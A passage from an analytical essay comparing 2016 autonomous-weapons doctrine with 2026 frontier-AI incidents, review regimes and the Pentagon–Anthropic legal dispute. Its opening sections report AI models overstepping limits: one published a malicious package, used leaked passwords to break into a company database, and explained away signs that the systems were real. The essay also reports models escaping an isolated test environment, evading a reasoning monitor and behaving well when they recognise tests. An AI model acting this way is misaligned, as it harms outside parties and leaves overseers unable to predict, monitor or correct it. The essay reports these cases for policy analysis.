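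Anthropic considered the case of Claude Mythos 5 the most worrying. The model found a disposable email service, used it to register with the public repository from which most Python users install software, and uploaded a malicious package. Fifteen systems installed it. One of them leaked passwords, which the model used to enter a security company's database. Anyone who had answered the 2016 questions beforehand would have estimated that the model could reach only one test machine.

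The older account explains much of this. The faulty setup was an ordinary human error, and the models pursued a narrow task in surroundings that nobody had prepared them for. All four runs of Opus 4.7 attacked the same company, as one would expect of identical systems with the same flaw. Correction was also slow, as Anthropic did not find the January 2026 Opus 4.6 intrusion until August. Limiting damage potential would have worked too, since Anthropic believes none of the incidents would have occurred if the exercises had been cut off from the internet as planned.

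But isolation can also fail. OpenAI disclosed on July 21 that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

The older account is much weaker on how Mythos 5 handled evidence. In its written reasoning, the model repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation. To test this, researchers edited what it could see and restarted it from points in the record. Stronger signs that the systems were real made it more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but it stopped attacking only when the evidence was unambiguous. The researchers also showed the same computer output, without the task history, to separate copies of the model, which were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real.

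The model could therefore interpret the evidence correctly, but tended not to when the correct interpretation would have ended its task. Anthropic called this biased reasoning. It also identified a second problem, recklessness, which it defined as a willingness to do harm to finish a task. In July it had described the incidents as closer to operational failures, but in September it withdrew that view and said it had relied too heavily on the models' statements about their beliefs.

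A supervisor can make the same mistake. Anthropic tested new software that checks a model's reasoning for sabotage or extreme recklessness. It would have missed the Mythos 5 intrusion, because the model's reasoning led it to classify the surroundings as simulated. Danzig had warned that a person who knows only what a machine supplies can't independently check it. This case is harder, because the misleading information is the machine's explanation of its own conduct. Other monitors that Anthropic tested, including ones that can block a model's actions, would have caught the attack.

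In these incidents, Anthropic found no goal beyond the assigned exercise, no cooperation between models and no attempt to conceal evidence. The signs of dishonesty were faint. Mythos 5 was more likely to admit possible harm when researchers told it that no outside observer would see its answers, and studies of its internal activity weakly suggested that some of its statements expressed more confidence than its internal state did. The incidents fall somewhere between the brittle failures described in the 2016 report and the scheming that some researchers fear.

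Such incidents also seem to be rare. After finding the fourth, Anthropic searched about 481 million records of its models' work and found no other case as severe, though in most of those records the model probably had little opportunity for one. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 case, that model took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and two newer models about 30 per cent. Anthropic was assessing its own products, so it is important that it has signed an agreement with METR, an organisation that tests AI models, for an independent investigation.

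### Does the 2016 definition already cover this?

Scharre defined a loss of control as a system no longer behaving as its operators intend. Arguably, nothing was missing, because this definition doesn't specify a cause and so covers a model that pursues a goal nobody gave it or lies about what it has done. The remedy of limiting the damage a system can do doesn't depend on the cause either. Disconnecting a machine from the internet protects outsiders from both a confused model and a deceitful one, as long as the machine stays disconnected.

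This is a good defence of the definition, but it doesn't fix the rest of the method. Operators also have to predict a system's behaviour and correct its failures, and deception undermines both.

Tests can predict a weapon's failure rate only if it behaves in war as it did in the trials. On that assumption, the testers of the imaginary munition that passed 300 trials could be confident that its failure rate was below 1 per cent. Suppose a model also passes 300 trials, but recognises nine out of ten as tests and always behaves well in those. Only the other 30 trials are evidence of how it will behave in real use, so the testers can be confident only that its failure rate is below about 10 per cent. They also don't know which 30 those are, or whether there are any. More trials of the same kind won't help if the model recognises every one.

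Operators need information about a system to correct it. In a footnote, Scharre assumed that the operator of a semi-autonomous system receives "sufficient information about the system's behavior to make an informed decision". A bad display can make that assumption false by accident, as happened on the *Vincennes*, but a deceptive system would do so systematically, and most reliably when the operator had reason to intervene. Researchers have responded with methods that the weapons literature did not need, such as examining a model's internal activity and rerunning the model with altered evidence.

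### Who reviews the machine

The Pentagon dealt with dangerous weapons by having senior officials review them. Contractors develop weapons mainly because the military may buy them, so three officials can stop a weapon by withholding approval. Frontier models reach the market without that review, and the military is only one of their many customers.

| | Weapon under Directive 3000.09 | Frontier model |
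|---|---|---|
| Main customer | The US military | Businesses and the public |
| What reviewers examine | One system and its intended use | The most dangerous things the model can do |
| What brings stricter rules | Choosing targets without a human | The computing power used in training, or worrying test results |
| Who can say no | Senior officials | Mostly the company, within the law |
| What outsiders see | Almost nothing about individual reviews | Test results and policies that companies publish |

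Capability tests measure, for example, how well a model can hack into a network. In 2023, companies began to publish safety frameworks, which commit them to stricter safeguards if their models reach certain levels of capability. Lawmakers needed a way to single out powerful models before anyone knew what they could do, so California's SB 53 and the European Union's AI Act use the amount of computing power that went into training.

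These arrangements came largely from AI companies, researchers who test models, and lawmakers, and drew little on the CNAS research on weapons. Computing power is a partial exception, because CNAS recommended limits on exports of chipmaking equipment in 2019, and in 2022 Scharre and Lamberth considered chip controls as a way to enforce arms control. But those proposals were meant to restrain rival countries, not to decide which American models need closer examination.

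The newer system, in which companies test their own models, is better at finding unintended dangers but worse at stopping a product, because a company loses money if it delays a release, while an under secretary who rejects a weapon usually does not. Both systems can miss whatever the testers did not think of. Anthropic's pre-release checks had never included a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs of whether it was simulated or real. Similarly, nobody had tested how the F-22's software would handle the international date line.

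The Pentagon's review would apply to a frontier model if the military put one in an autonomous weapon that isn't exempt, but it would be awkward to carry out. The directive requires a new senior review when a weapon's algorithms change so much that it falls outside the earlier approval. Claude models can't be updated like conventional software, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic has to train a new model and replace the old one completely. If a replacement arrived every few months, officials would have to repeat the review each time, keep an outdated model in the weapon, or be lenient about what counts as a substantial change.

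### The 2026 dispute over military use

In early 2026 the debates on weapons and on frontier models came together in a dispute over whether an AI company may restrict how the military uses its models. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the military allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence but prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and mass surveillance of Americans. These limits existed only in the contract, and Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see how the military used the model.

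In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. On February 24 he gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would either designate it a risk to the military's supply chain or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Judge Rita Lin later observed that the first threat treated Anthropic as a danger to national security, while the second treated it as essential to national security.

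Anthropic refused. On February 27 President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from doing business with the company. OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon hours later, according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). In an internal memo that later leaked, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, dismissed the "safety layer" in that deal as "safety theater". Some OpenAI and Google employees nevertheless filed, in their personal capacities, a brief supporting Anthropic.

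### The case on each side

Anthropic's argument about weapons was mainly about reliability. Amodei accepted that autonomous weapons might prove critical for national defence, but said that today's frontier models are "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". In an email to the Pentagon, he explained the proposed limits by citing the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". This reasoning is close to Scharre's in 2016, though there is no evidence that Amodei took it from him.

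The incidents of 2026 give the argument some support, although Anthropic had not yet found them when it refused in February. A model that explains away signs that its target is real would be a poor replacement for Stanislav Petrov, who distrusted an alarm because the attack it reported made no sense. But the incidents took place in hacking exercises with the usual safeguards switched off, so they provide little evidence of how well a model would identify a tank.

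The government's case was about authority over military decisions. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, said Anthropic executives had told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to request an exception to a limit. He also objected that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Press reports had linked the model to the capture of the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. Amodei told the Pentagon that the company did not object to the use in question.

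Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank that filed a brief for the government, put the principle more carefully. In an AFPI statement, he accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but said it may not become part of military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations".

The objection is strong if a commander under attack has to call a supplier. It is weaker if both sides know the limit before they sign, because the Pentagon can buy from someone else, as it did. Defence suppliers don't normally tell the military how to use their weapons, but a missile maker sells a product designed and tested for a known purpose. "All lawful uses" covers purposes for which Anthropic had not designed or tested Claude. The difficulty of assessing a machine without a defined task thus led to a contract dispute.

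### How Directive 3000.09 came into it

Under an "all lawful uses" clause, the Pentagon's own rules would have been the main safeguard against the premature use of Claude in weapons. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) cites Directive 3000.09 as the process for approving autonomous weapons. The directive doesn't require a human in the loop, so it allowed the Pentagon to put Claude in a weapon that chose its own targets if the weapon was lawful and passed the directive's senior review. Anthropic's terms prohibited that use.

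As of April, the Pentagon was not publicly known to be using any frontier model in an autonomous weapon, so the two sides were arguing about whether to permit such use in the future. The directive offers some reassurance because it requires realistic testing and two rounds of approval, but it is a policy, not a law. The deputy secretary can waive the senior review, and in June the president ordered a new version. A company that relied on the directive would be trusting the Pentagon, its customer, not to relax the rules. The researchers noted that Congress could write the directive's requirements into law or refuse to fund certain uses of AI.

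### The courts

Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9 because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. On August 27, Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for the company on nearly all its claims. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a fair process. Michael had warned in a four-page memo that the Pentagon would have to operate "a black box controlled by a hostile party". By the time of the ruling, the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box AI model, and its remaining objection was that it could not trust the company. Lin also wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

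On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington ruled the other way, 2–1. It held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating Claude as a security risk under a 2018 law on government supply chains, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The majority found that Hegseth had acted within the law and the constitution, and that balancing the risks of new technology was his responsibility, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The two rulings concern different statutes, but they conflict on whether the government violated Anthropic's constitutional rights.

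On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. A week later, 17 former officials, including former national security advisers Susan Rice and Jake Sullivan, filed a brief in support, as Vincent (2026) reported in DefenseScoop. They argued that a lawful process would have considered the specific risks of lethal autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. In effect, they were complaining that the government had examined the supplier instead of the weapon, which Directive 3000.09 tells officials to examine.

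The request was still pending on November 20, when Morse (2026) judged in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that by September the Pentagon was preparing to make that move without waiting for the outcome.

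A rehearing would settle whether the Pentagon may exclude Anthropic in this way, but not whether a frontier model is reliable enough to choose targets. The Pentagon still makes that decision unless Congress intervenes. In October, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urged lawmakers to intervene through the defence bill for 2027.
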